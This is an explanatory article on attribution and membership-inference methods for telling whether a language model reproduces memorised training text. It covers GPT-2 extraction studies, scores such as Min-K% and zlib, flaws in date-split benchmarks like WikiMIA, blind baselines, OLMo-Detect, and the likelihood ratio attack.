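# Attribution methods for detecting whether a language model reproduces memorised training text

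## What it means to trace a model's output to its training text

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on a corpus that can contain trillions of words. Much of what it writes is new, but models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Attribution methods are tests that researchers, rights holders and courts use to try to establish whether a passage was in the corpus and whether the model stored it. The answer can matter in lawsuits. When the New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023, its complaint included GPT-4 outputs that matched Times articles for hundreds of words with only scattered changes (Cooper and Grimmelmann, *The Files are in the Computer*, 2024).

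The best-known early demonstration used GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tried to recover some of that text from the model alone. They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) each. It generated a third of the samples without a prompt, a third without a prompt but with more randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third from a prompt of 5 to 10 tokens of web text.

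"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" ranked three sets of GPT-2 samples by six scores, each a simple form of membership inference, which means using a model's behaviour to decide whether a text was in its training data without seeing that data. The researchers took 100 samples from the top of each of the 18 rankings, 1,800 in all, and searched for exact matches with Google. OpenAI, which built GPT-2, checked the same samples against the training data. These checks confirmed 604 samples as memorised, about a third.

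Ranking samples by probability alone worked badly. Of the 100 unprompted samples that GPT-2 rated most probable, only 9 contained memorised text, and with more random openings only 3 did. The rest were mostly texts that any model predicts easily, such as a single repeated phrase. Scores that compared GPT-2's probability with a second measure worked much better. One such score ranked a sample highly if GPT-2 predicted it well but the file-compression program zlib could not shrink it much. Among samples prompted with web text, 67 of the 100 chosen by that score contained memorised text. Researchers still generate samples and then rank them. *AttenMIA* (2026) tries a new ranking score on GPT-2, and *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) examines whether membership tests can reduce the number of false extractions.

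### Membership, memorisation and cause

OpenAI's check showed that the 604 texts were in the training data, but that alone does not establish that GPT-2 had memorised them or that the training copies caused the outputs.

Membership in the training data depends on a rule for what counts as the same text. OpenAI's team counted a sample as present if all its 3-grams (runs of three consecutive units of text) occurred close together in the data. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this rule misses nothing but sometimes confirms a passage that is not there. Stricter rules also have gaps. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) examines how a model can complete a passage word for word even when no training document contains it under the chosen rule.

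A model has memorised a training text if it gives that text a higher probability than general knowledge of the language would explain. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example "The murder was committed by John Doe". This sentence may well be in the corpus, and a model may well finish it correctly, but a model that had never seen it could do so too, because "John Doe" is the usual placeholder name in English. By contrast, GPT-2 produced a 128-bit identifier made of random digits and letters that occurred in a single training document. General knowledge of English doesn't help to predict such a string, so the model must have stored it.

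Most text lies between these two cases, and Tiwari and colleagues propose a way to measure where. They calculate how probable a continuation is after its own opening, then how probable it is on average after 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data, and divide the first by the second. A phrase about a tributary to Saginaw Bay scored 2.9. A line of what looks like game code, ending in "South Atlantic Sea Zone", scored 4,052. In the largest models of two families, OPT and Llama, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that an older criterion would label memorised turned out to be merely common. The highest share, as expected, was for four-token names of people and places. The cut-off between "common" and "memorised" is also a judgement. Tiwari and colleagues set it from examples they considered easy to predict, and it guarantees no particular error rate.

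A cleaner definition, called counterfactual memorisation, measures how much better models do on a text if they were trained on it than if they were not. Because this requires training extra models, researchers have developed substitutes that need less compute.

Memorisation differs from extraction, which means getting the model to output the memorised text. Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that memorisation happens during training and is a property of the model, whereas extraction happens later and depends on the prompt. GPT-2 correctly continued the prompt "3.14159" for 25 digits of pi, and the prompt "pi is 3.14159" for 799. Carlini and colleagues found 273 memorised samples by prompting with the openings of web texts. The model did not reliably reproduce any of them from the same opening, but it reproduced nearly all of them when the prompt included everything before the memorised part. A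 failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the model did not memorise the text.

Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. A model asked to repeat a sentence will usually do so, and even if it has memorised that sentence from its training data, the output came from the prompt. Carlini and colleagues faced this problem when defining extraction and avoided it by using only short prompts. Copies also make cause hard to establish, because a web page can match an output exactly even though the model learned the passage from another page. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative sources, which support or match an output, from contributive sources, which are training documents that influenced the model to produce it. Training data attribution aims to find contributive sources by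 scoring training documents on how much each contributed to a given output. An output may have several contributive sources, as when some GPT-2 samples joined memorised snippets from unrelated documents into one false story.

### Probability, loss and gradient

For any text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "once upon a", to take Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model that has trained on fairy tales will probably favour "time". A separate procedure picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model computes a new set of probabilities. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

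Pr(x₁, …, xₙ) = Pr(x₁) × Pr(x₂ | x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Suppose the text so far is "Once", and the model gives "upon" a probability of 0.5, then "a" 0.8, then "time" 0.9. The continuation has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Over long texts such products become tiny, so researchers add the negative logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here gives 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. The loss is the average over the three tokens, 0.34. A low loss means the text was easy for the model to predict. If the last word had been "lunch", with a probability of 0.001, the loss would have been 2.61. The GPT-2 study used perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is 1.4 for the ending "time" and 13.6 for "lunch".

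Small differences in probability per token compound quickly. At 0.9 per token, a passage of 50 tokens (about 37 English words) has a probability of roughly 0.5%, so the model would produce the whole passage about once in 190 samples. At 0.1 per token, the probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ and the passage will almost never appear by chance. Tiwari and colleagues count a 50-token continuation as extractable if its probability exceeds one in 10,000, or about 0.83 per token.

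Loss depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. If raising one parameter by 0.01 lowers the loss on "upon a time" from 0.340 to 0.338, the slope for that parameter is −0.2. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the parameters, and it shows how to change them to alter the loss on that text most quickly. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on some text, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

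If a gradient step that lowers the loss on a training document also lowers the loss on a particular output, then training on that document made the output slightly more probable. Influence functions use this relationship to estimate how an output would change if a document were removed and the model retrained.

### What a tester has access to

Few testers have the access needed to compute all of these quantities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) is about safety testing, but its terms for levels of access also apply here. Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its gradients. Usage varies, though. Carlini and colleagues called their attack on GPT-2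 black-box although it relied on token probabilities. Even full access to a model may not include its training corpus, since a company can publish the model's weights (its parameters) without releasing the corpus.

A tester who has only the model's outputs can run completion tests, which give the model the start of a known text and check whether it produces the rest. A long, exact and unusual continuation is good evidence that the model memorised the text, and therefore that the text was in its training data, if the passage was not in the prompt and the model could not look it up. The test does not identify which training document the model memorised it from.

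Outputs can also yield rough probabilities. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) ask a model for the next word many times and count how often it returns the correct one. For GPT-5-Chat and two other commercial models, they took only 10 samples per word to save money. A word with a true probability of 3% usually doesn't appear in 10 samples, so the method also gives partial credit for words of similar meaning. The result is a fairly imprecise estimate of the model's loss.

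A tester who has token probabilities can calculate the loss exactly and run the standard membership tests, and can also measure memorisation if there is something to compare the loss with. The probabilities do not establish what caused the output. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) relies on the fact that some commercial services provide token probabilities, while *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) points out that many do not. Users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message showing that such requests are refused for reasoning models.

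A tester who has a model's weights can compute exact probabilities and gradients without a company's permission. But a gradient calculation can only compare an output with documents the tester already has. Without the training corpus, the tester can test whether a particular article influenced the model towards an output, but not which of a billion documents influenced it most.

Searching the corpus shows whether a passage was in the training data, under whatever matching rule the tester adopts. It doesn't show what the model retained, so testing for memorisation also requires the model. With the corpus, the training recipe and enough computing power, a tester can remove a passage, retrain the model and see what changes. This is the closest thing to a direct test of both whether the model memorised the passage and whether the passage caused the output. It takes a lot of computation even for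 a small model. To test 50 passages on a model with only 124 million parameters, Tiwari and colleagues needed 50 additional training runs for each random starting point.

### How often a test accuses wrongly

Most membership tests give each text a score, and the tester picks a threshold above which the test flags a text as a member of the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never raises either.

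To compare tests without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Tests with similar AUCs can perform very differently when false positives are rare, which is the performance that matters most in an accusation. Niu and colleagues ran their own test and an older one on the same model and texts, and got AUCs of 0.872 and 0.855. With the false-positive rate held at 5%, their test identified 49% of members and the older one 14%.

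Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are members. Unlike the other measures, it depends on how common members were among the texts to begin with. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, whose subject is image and data classifiers but whose arithmetic is general, use this formula, in which p is the share of members among the texts under test:

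precision = (p × true-positive rate) / (p × true-positive rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

Imagine a million passages of which 1% are members, and a test that catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members.

| | Passages | Flagged as members |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 990,000 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,900 |

Precision is 1,000 out of 10,900, or about 9%. More than nine accusations in ten are false, although the test clears 99% of non-members.

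Even a stronger test can be wrong about most of the passages it flags. On the three commercial models, Niu and colleagues report an average true-positive rate of 42% at a false-positive rate of 5%. They used equal numbers of members and non-members, so those rates give a precision of 89%. In the million passages above, the same rates would produce 4,200 correct accusations and 49,500 wrong ones, a precision of 8%. Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95% before anyone treats an accusation as reliable. To reach 95% on the million passages, a test that catches 10% of members could flag no more than about one non-member in 19,000.

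The assumed 1% will often be too low. A publisher who tests articles from a popular news site has good reason to expect many of them in the corpus. If half the passages were in the corpus, the test in the table would have a precision of 91%.

The names of these measures can be misleading in older literature. Carlini and colleagues describe their 604 hits in 1,800 as a "true positive rate" of 33.5%, but this figure is the precision. Their AIhub post, *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?* (2021), does use the word "precision". Their true-positive rate in the usual sense is unknown, because nobody checked the other 598,200 samples for memorised text.

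False-positive rates are hard to obtain. Measuring how often a test would wrongly flag a particular passage requires a model identical to the suspect model except that it never trained on that passage. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports the objection that such models are not feasible to train. Testers instead use matched controls, which are texts they know were absent from the training data and that resemble the suspected text in source, style and length. If the controls differ from the suspected texts in some other way, such as date or topic, the test may be detecting that difference, and its apparent false-positive rate will not hold for other texts.

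## WikiMIA: a benchmark on which membership tests seemed to work

To measure how well a membership test works, researchers need texts whose membership they already know. They have none for most large models, because the developers do not publish the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) uses dates to separate members from non-members. Its benchmark is WikiMIA, where MIA stands for "membership inference attack", the usual name for such a test. The members are 394 Wikipedia pages about events, all from before 2017, chosen because most language models train on Wikipedia. The non-members are 394 pages about events from 2023 or later, which a model released before 2023 cannot have trained on.

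The benchmark can be used with any model trained in the right period, without access to its training corpus. The team cut the pages to lengths between 32 and 256 words, because short texts are harder to classify. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase the pages to see whether a test could still detect reworded text.

### Four scores and a worked example

The main scores that researchers have tried on WikiMIA all start from the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text. The simplest is the loss:

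loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A low loss points towards membership. The zlib score, which Carlini and colleagues used on GPT-2, divides the loss by the size of the text in bytes after compression:

zlib score(x) = loss(x) / compressed size(x)

Repetitive text compresses to very few bytes. Dividing by that small number raises the text's score, so the tester is less likely to flag it.

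Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced a third score, Min-K%, together with the benchmark. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives a very low probability, and that a training text contains fewer of them. Min-K% therefore averages the log probabilities of only the least probable k% of tokens, a set written here as S:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S

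They set k to 20. The score is always negative, and a score closer to zero points towards membership.

Take the invented sentence "The lighthouse keeper fed seven pelicans before the storm." and suppose that a model gives its ten tokens these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| lighthouse | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| keeper | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| fed | 0.01 | 4.61 |
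| seven | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| pelicans | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| before | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| storm | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| . | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The negative logs add up to 29.4, so the loss is 2.94. With k at 20, Min-K% uses only the two least probable tokens, "lighthouse" and "pelicans", and gives −6.56. Suppose training on the sentence raises the probability of "pelicans" to 0.05 and changes nothing else. The loss falls to 2.55. The two least probable tokens are now "lighthouse" and "fed", and Min-K% rises to −5.41, which is about three times the change in loss. But an average over two tokens also varies more between sentences, so a bigger change does not guarantee a better test.

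Min-K% has an obvious weakness. A sentence made only of common words contains no very improbable tokens, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to label such text as training data even when it is not. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, tried to correct for predictability by comparing each token with the alternatives the model could have chosen:

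token score = (log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over the whole vocabulary at that position, weighted by the model's own probabilities. The final score averages the lowest k% of token scores. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2. If eight alternatives have 0.1 each, the token is the most likely one and scores +2. If a single alternative has 0.8, the token scores −2. Loss and Min-K% would give the token the same score in both cases.

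### The first results

These scores appeared to work on WikiMIA, and to be improving. Shi, Ajith and colleagues reported average AUCs of 0.65 for zlib, 0.67 for plain loss and 0.72 for Min-K% across five models and both original and paraphrased text. Zhang and colleagues reported averages of 0.68 for Min-K% and 0.78 for Min-K%++ on the original 32-word texts, where Min-K%++ scored about 0.85 on Meta's LLaMA models.

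Shi, Ajith and colleagues also used Min-K% to test whether GPT-3 had been trained on copyrighted books. To set a threshold, they used 50 books that ChatGPT had apparently memorised and 50 books first published in 2023, with 100 excerpts from each book. Min-K% separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.88. They then ran the test on 100 books from Books3, a collection that includes copyrighted works. In nearly 90% of those books, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data.

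### The same tests on text of the same age

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) repeated the exercise without the gap in dates. Duan, Suri and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public corpus. The Pile comes with a test set that covers the same sources and period but that Pythia did not train on. For each of seven sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, the team drew 1,000 members from the training set and 1,000 non-members from the test set. They published the texts and code as a benchmark called MIMIR.

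Most of the attacks' success disappeared. Loss had an AUC of 0.513, zlib 0.515 and Min-K% 0.521 on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using texts from the whole Pile. The best attack compared Pythia's loss with that of another language model and reached 0.558. No attack got above 0.6 on any source except GitHub. Min-K%++ did little better when Zhang and colleagues tried it on MIMIR, averaging between 0.52 and 0.59 depending on model size.

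One reason is that large models usually go through their training data about once, so a single document changes them very little. Duan and colleagues checked this on models that had each processed 55 billion tokens, in anywhere from 1 to 14 passes over their data. The AUC rose steadily with the number of passes. Another reason is that "non-member" text is rarely all new. In the average Wikipedia non-member, over 30% of the seven-word runs also occurred somewhere in the Pile, and in the average GitHub non-member, 77% did.

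Duan and colleagues then put the date gap back. They kept Wikipedia members from the Pile but took the non-members from pages created in August 2023 or later. The AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model rose at once:

| Attack | Non-members from the Pile's test set | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Comparison with another model | 0.579 | 0.796 |

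A difference in age can produce this effect without any memorisation. A page about an event in 2023 contains names and phrases that were rare or unknown when the model was trained, so the model gives them low probabilities. A page about a 2014 election has no such words, and even if that page was never in the corpus, the model probably trained on other accounts of the election and will predict the page fairly well. A threshold on the loss then separates old text from new text. Topic can have the same effect. If all the members were about football and all the non-members about organic chemistry, their losses would probably differ even on a model trained on neither set.

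The date gap also makes false-positive rates look too low. Duan and colleagues set thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of the newer Wikipedia pages, then applied them to older non-members from the Pile. The loss and Min-K% tests each wrongly flagged about 24% of these. When the thresholds were set for a 1% false-positive rate on the newer pages, the rate on the Pile non-members was about 10%.

The GPT-3 experiment has this flaw, since all its non-member books were from 2023. It included no older books known to be absent from GPT-3's training data, so its false-positive rate for books like those in Books3 is unknown. GPT-3 may well have trained on many of the 100 books, but the flagged excerpts are weak evidence that it did.

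### Guessing membership without the model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well membership can be guessed without querying the language model. Their simplest blind baseline extracts every date from a text and guesses "member" if the latest one is before 2023. On WikiMIA, at a false-positive rate of 5%, it identified 52.3% of members, compared with 43.2% for Min-K%++, the best published attack at the time. A second baseline learned from 80% of the texts which words were more common in members. At the same false-positive rate, it identified 94.7% of members in the remaining 20%.

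The word classifier had an advantage because it learned from labelled members and non-members, which Min-K%++ does not use. Its success also does not prove that Min-K%++ detects only dates. But the text alone is almost enough to tell members from non-members on WikiMIA, so a high score there is not evidence that an attack has extracted any information from the model.

Das and colleagues found similar problems in seven other datasets, including one of image captions. Some clues were as small as the ending of a web link. In one dataset of Project Gutenberg books, members and non-members were all first published between 1850 and 1910, but volunteers added the non-members to the site later, after a link in the site's preface had changed from ".htm" to ".html". Using such clues, a blind baseline found 55.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, against 18.8% for the best attack. Using only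 the text of the books, the baseline found 16.6%, slightly less than the attack.

Another dataset compared arXiv papers from two consecutive months, February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a label from a conference whose deadline fell that month. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the blind baseline found only 2.7% of members, but the best attack found slightly fewer, 2.5%.

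A blind word classifier reached an AUC of 0.914 on the books that Shi, Ajith and colleagues had used with GPT-3, compared with 0.88 for Min-K%. Part of the classifier's performance came from recognising authors and characters. When no author appeared in both the training and test halves of the experiment, its AUC fell to 0.803, below Min-K% but still far above chance.

### OLMo-Detect

Das and colleagues recommended that researchers use models with a random split between training and test data, or compare every attack with a strong blind baseline. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark with closely matched texts and checked it with such a baseline. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published all the training data. The benchmark covers nine kinds of text from three training stages: general pre-training, a shorter "mid-training" stage on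 selected data, and post-training on instructions and worked answers.

The team began with the non-members, which they took from unused parts of the same sources. They split each candidate into overlapping 13-grams and looked these up in the model's training corpus with a search index called infini-gram. If 20% or more of the 13-grams occurred there, they discarded the candidate. MIMIR's equivalent filter had allowed up to 80%. The team left out two further kinds of text because no candidates passed the filter. On average, 5.3% of the 13-grams in the remaining non-members occurred in the corpus.

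They then searched OLMo 2's training data for members that matched the non-members on three axes:

- Text quality. For three of the nine kinds of text, OLMo 2's developers had kept only documents above a quality threshold. The benchmark takes members from just above that threshold and non-members from just below it.
- Date. Where timestamps existed, the team matched their average and spread. For scientific papers, the average dates of the two groups are one day apart.
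- Vocabulary. For all nine kinds of text, the team matched how often each token occurs.

As a check, a classifier was trained to guess membership from word counts alone. Its AUC averaged 0.50 and was between 0.48 and 0.52 on each kind of text.

Word counts cannot rule out every difference between members and non-members. The 13-gram filter removes non-members that share many phrases with the corpus, but nothing limits how many phrases a member shares with other training documents. When Duan and colleagues removed Wikipedia non-members with more than 20% overlap in 7-grams, the AUC for plain loss rose from 0.516 to 0.666, because the remaining non-members were unusual texts. OLMo-Detect's longer n-grams and matched vocabulary should reduce this effect but may not eliminate it.

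Shi, Xiang and colleagues ran 15 unsupervised attacks, which use no labelled examples, on OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The average AUC was 0.58. The best attack was zlib, one of the oldest, with 0.68. They also ran three supervised attacks, which learn from texts labelled as members or non-members. The best of these also reached 0.68, but fell to 0.61 on a kind of text it had not learned from. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) reports AUCs below 0.7 in practical settings even for attacks using LiRA, a method that trains many reference models for comparison.

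The ranking of the four scores changed completely. In this table, the WikiMIA column averages results from five models on original 32-word texts, the MIMIR column shows results for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the OLMo-Detect column averages results from the four OLMo 2 models.

| Score | WikiMIA | MIMIR | OLMo-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| zlib | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
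| Min-K% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Min-K%++ went from clearly the best to clearly the worst. Shi, Xiang and colleagues suggest that its correction for each token removes part of the real signal. The ReCaLL attack fell even further. It places known non-members before a text and measures how much this changes the text's probability. Yi and Li (2026) found in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* that ReCaLL averaged an AUC of about 0.85 on WikiMIA, higher than any other attack they tried. Its average on OLMo-Detect was 0.46.

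#### Where the attacks do work

The AUCs for loss and zlib are about as high on OLMo-Detect as on WikiMIA, but most of that success comes from three subsets that contain curated maths, meaning problems and solutions from purpose-built collections. Attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.86 on curated maths and 0.59 on everything else. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, zlib reached 0.89 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 with the 32-billion one. Zlib did at least as well on the newer OLMo 3 models.

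Mathematical content does not explain this, since the same attacks averaged only 0.57 on maths from ordinary web pages. Repetition does not seem to explain it either. The benchmark's web pages each appeared nine times on average in the training data and had an AUC of 0.62, while solutions from one maths collection appeared 1.5 times and had an AUC of 0.74. ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.10 on GSM8K, so it nearly always ranked non-members above members. The problems share a rigid format, so the text that ReCaLL places before them worked as an example and made the members easier to predict.

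Membership was somewhat easier to detect in larger models, but the gains were small above 13 billion parameters. The average AUC of the unsupervised attacks was 0.56 at 1 billion parameters, 0.58 at 7 billion, 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. For the more effective attacks, it rose from 0.61 at 1 billion to 0.68 at 13 billion, and by only another 0.01 at 32 billion.

#### Undoing the match

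To see how much the matching mattered, the team made a second version with randomly drawn members and the same non-members. They could do this for seven of the nine kinds of text. The AUC of every attack tested changed significantly on at least three of those seven, and the largest single change was 0.42.

The mismatch also changed scores in both directions. On maths from web pages, it raised the AUC for plain loss by 0.29 and lowered the AUC for zlib by 0.31. A badly matched benchmark can therefore hide a real signal as well as create a false one, and researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

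### Newer attacks and their benchmarks

Researchers continue to propose new scores, and many of the published gains come from benchmarks with a date gap. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, subtract the model's uncertainty from its loss:

score(x) = loss(x) − λ × entropy(x)

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If two texts have the same loss, the one with higher entropy gets the lower score and looks more like a member. The name comes from a thermodynamic formula of the same form. In practice, the method averages only over the first occurrence of each token, because repeated words are easier to predict.

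With λ set to 1, the score for a single token is the numerator of Min-K%++ with its sign reversed, so the poor result for Min-K%++ on OLMo-Detect is a reason for caution here too. Ke and colleagues' mathematical argument also assumes that members and non-members come from the same distribution, but their experiments include WikiMIA and StackMIAsub, which comes from a benchmark of Stack Exchange posts with a similar date gap. They report an AUC up to 3.5% higher than earlier attacks, but an attack on WikiMIA also has to be compared with a word classifier, which finds 94.7% of members. *Gap-K%* (2026), which scores the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction, uses WikiMIA and MIMIR.

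Some attacks need only the model's outputs. One, SaMIA, gives the model the start of a text, samples several continuations and measures how many n-grams of the real continuation they contain. Yi and Li found average AUCs between 0.58 and 0.66 for SaMIA on WikiMIA. Their own method samples one word at a time, as Niu and colleagues do, then repeats the process with known non-members in front of the text. It reached an AUC of about 0.73 when it gave partial credit for words of similar meaning, and 0.80 when it counted only exact matches. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the exact-match version found at most 26% of members on average.

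Yi and Li compared their method with ten others, all of which query the model. They used the version of MIMIR that excludes non-members with many shared 7-grams, and on that version even plain loss averages 0.74 for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. They also built WikiMIA-25 for newer models such as GPT-5-Chat. Its members date from 2015 and 2016 and its non-members from March to September 2025, so a blind baseline would probably do well on it.

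*Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) includes a blind baseline, which uses only the text, in its tests on data from the Pile. On GitHub, the attacks had only slightly higher AUCs than the blind baseline: 0.81 for plain loss and 0.85 for the new attack, CAMIA, compared with 0.79. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the blind baseline found no members, while loss found 37% and the best version of CAMIA 60%. This suggests that the attacks on GitHub text did use information from the model. On web pages and biomedical papers, neither the blind baseline nor any attack did much better than guessing.

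Among white-box attacks, *AttenMIA* uses attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction, and *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) uses gradients. Further training on a text the model has already learned should change its parameters very little, but the same is true of any text the model predicts almost perfectly, whether or not it was in the training data. Gradient scores therefore need the same matched non-members and blind baselines as plain loss. OLMo-Detect's tests cover only attackers who cannot see the model's weights or gradients, so they do not show how well white-box attacks work.

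## Membership tests that compare the model with 128 others

If a model's loss on a text is only 1.2 per token, the model may have trained on that text, or the text may be one that any model predicts well, such as a standard licence notice. Scores such as Min-K% are meant to distinguish these cases using only the suspect model and the text. A more direct method is to measure how well the text is predicted by reference models that never trained on it. The tester trains these models in the same way as the suspect model, but on data with known contents.

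Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, showed that a single loss can be a poor guide to membership. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, and guessed that images with a low loss were members. Their guesses were right 60% of the time over all the images, but only 48% of the time among the 1% with the lowest loss, where they should have been most reliable. Many of these were presumably easy images that the classifier would have got right without training on them. A high loss was much more informative, since every image in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member.

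### The likelihood ratio attack

The same paper introduced the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. For a language model it works like this:

1. Collect a large pool of texts and train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the models will have trained on any given text.
2. Calculate the suspected text's loss on every reference model, and keep the losses of the models that trained on it ("in") apart from the rest ("out").
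3. Fit a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to each group of losses. This takes four numbers, a mean and a variance for each curve.
4. Calculate the text's loss on the target model, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that loss by the height of the "out" curve.

The height of a curve with mean μ and variance σ² at a loss s is

p(s) = 1/√(2πσ²) × exp(−(s − μ)² / 2σ²)

and the score is

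LiRA(x) = p_in(s) / p_out(s)

A ratio above 1 favours membership. To decide which texts to flag as members, the tester runs the attack on known non-members and picks a threshold that wrongly flags no more than a chosen share of them. Each model trains on a random half of the pool, so the same set of reference models can be used to test every text in it.

Take two invented texts, an item from a parish newsletter and a software licence notice:

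| | Newsletter | Licence notice |
|---|---|---|
| "In" models: mean loss (variance) | 2.90 (0.0016) | 1.19 (0.0025) |
| "Out" models: mean loss (variance) | 3.00 (0.0025) | 1.20 (0.0025) |
| Loss on the target model | 2.91 | 1.19 |
| Height of the "in" curve | 9.67 | 7.98 |
| Height of the "out" curve | 1.58 | 7.82 |
| Ratio | 6.1 | 1.02 |

A test based on loss alone would pick the licence notice as the more likely member. LiRA finds moderate evidence that the newsletter is a member but almost no evidence either way for the notice, because models predict the notice equally well whether or not they trained on it. The odds that a text is a member depend on both the ratio and the share of candidate texts that are members. A ratio of 6.1 would imply an 86% chance of membership if half of all candidates were members, but only about a 6% chance if 1% were.

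The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics, justifies using this ratio. It states that, of all tests with a given false-positive rate, the one that puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio catches the most true cases. Applying the lemma exactly would require the probability of the whole trained model under each hypothesis, which nobody can calculate. Carlini, Chien and colleagues instead used only the model's loss on the example and assumed a bell curve, so LiRA approximates the best test. On CIFAR-10 it still found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates.

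### Counterfactual memorisation

The "in" and "out" losses also give an estimate of a text's counterfactual memorisation, the average benefit of having trained on it:

memorisation(x) = mean loss of "out" models − mean loss of "in" models

The measure is 0.10 per token for the newsletter and 0.01 for the licence notice. It describes the average effect of training on a text, over many possible models. LiRA uses the same two groups of losses to test which group one particular model's loss resembles.

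How well the test separates "in" models from "out" models depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of the losses. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.05, a gap of 0.10 is two standard deviations and gives an AUC of 0.92. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same gap gives an AUC of only 0.56. Models can therefore memorise a text to some degree on average without this being detectable in any one model. An AUC of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, if the ratio of gap to spread is the same for every text.

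### LiRA on language models

Training one large language model is expensive, so for years researchers either used tests without reference models or ran LiRA on small models and datasets. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran it at a much larger scale in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (earlier titled *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*). They trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture and 10 million to 1 billion parameters on texts from C4, a public collection of cleaned web pages. The largest training sets held about 50 million texts. Members and non-members were random halves of the same pool, so they did not differ systematically in date or topic.

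To choose the number of reference models, the team attacked a model with 140 million parameters that had trained on about 7 million texts. Going from 1 to 8 "in" models, with as many "out" models, raised the AUC by 13.3%. Going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, to 0.678, and doubling from 128 to 256 added 0.2%. They chose 128 reference models for most experiments, 64 trained with each text and 64 without. Loss was also a much better statistic than the model's raw output scores, which gave an AUC of 0.576.

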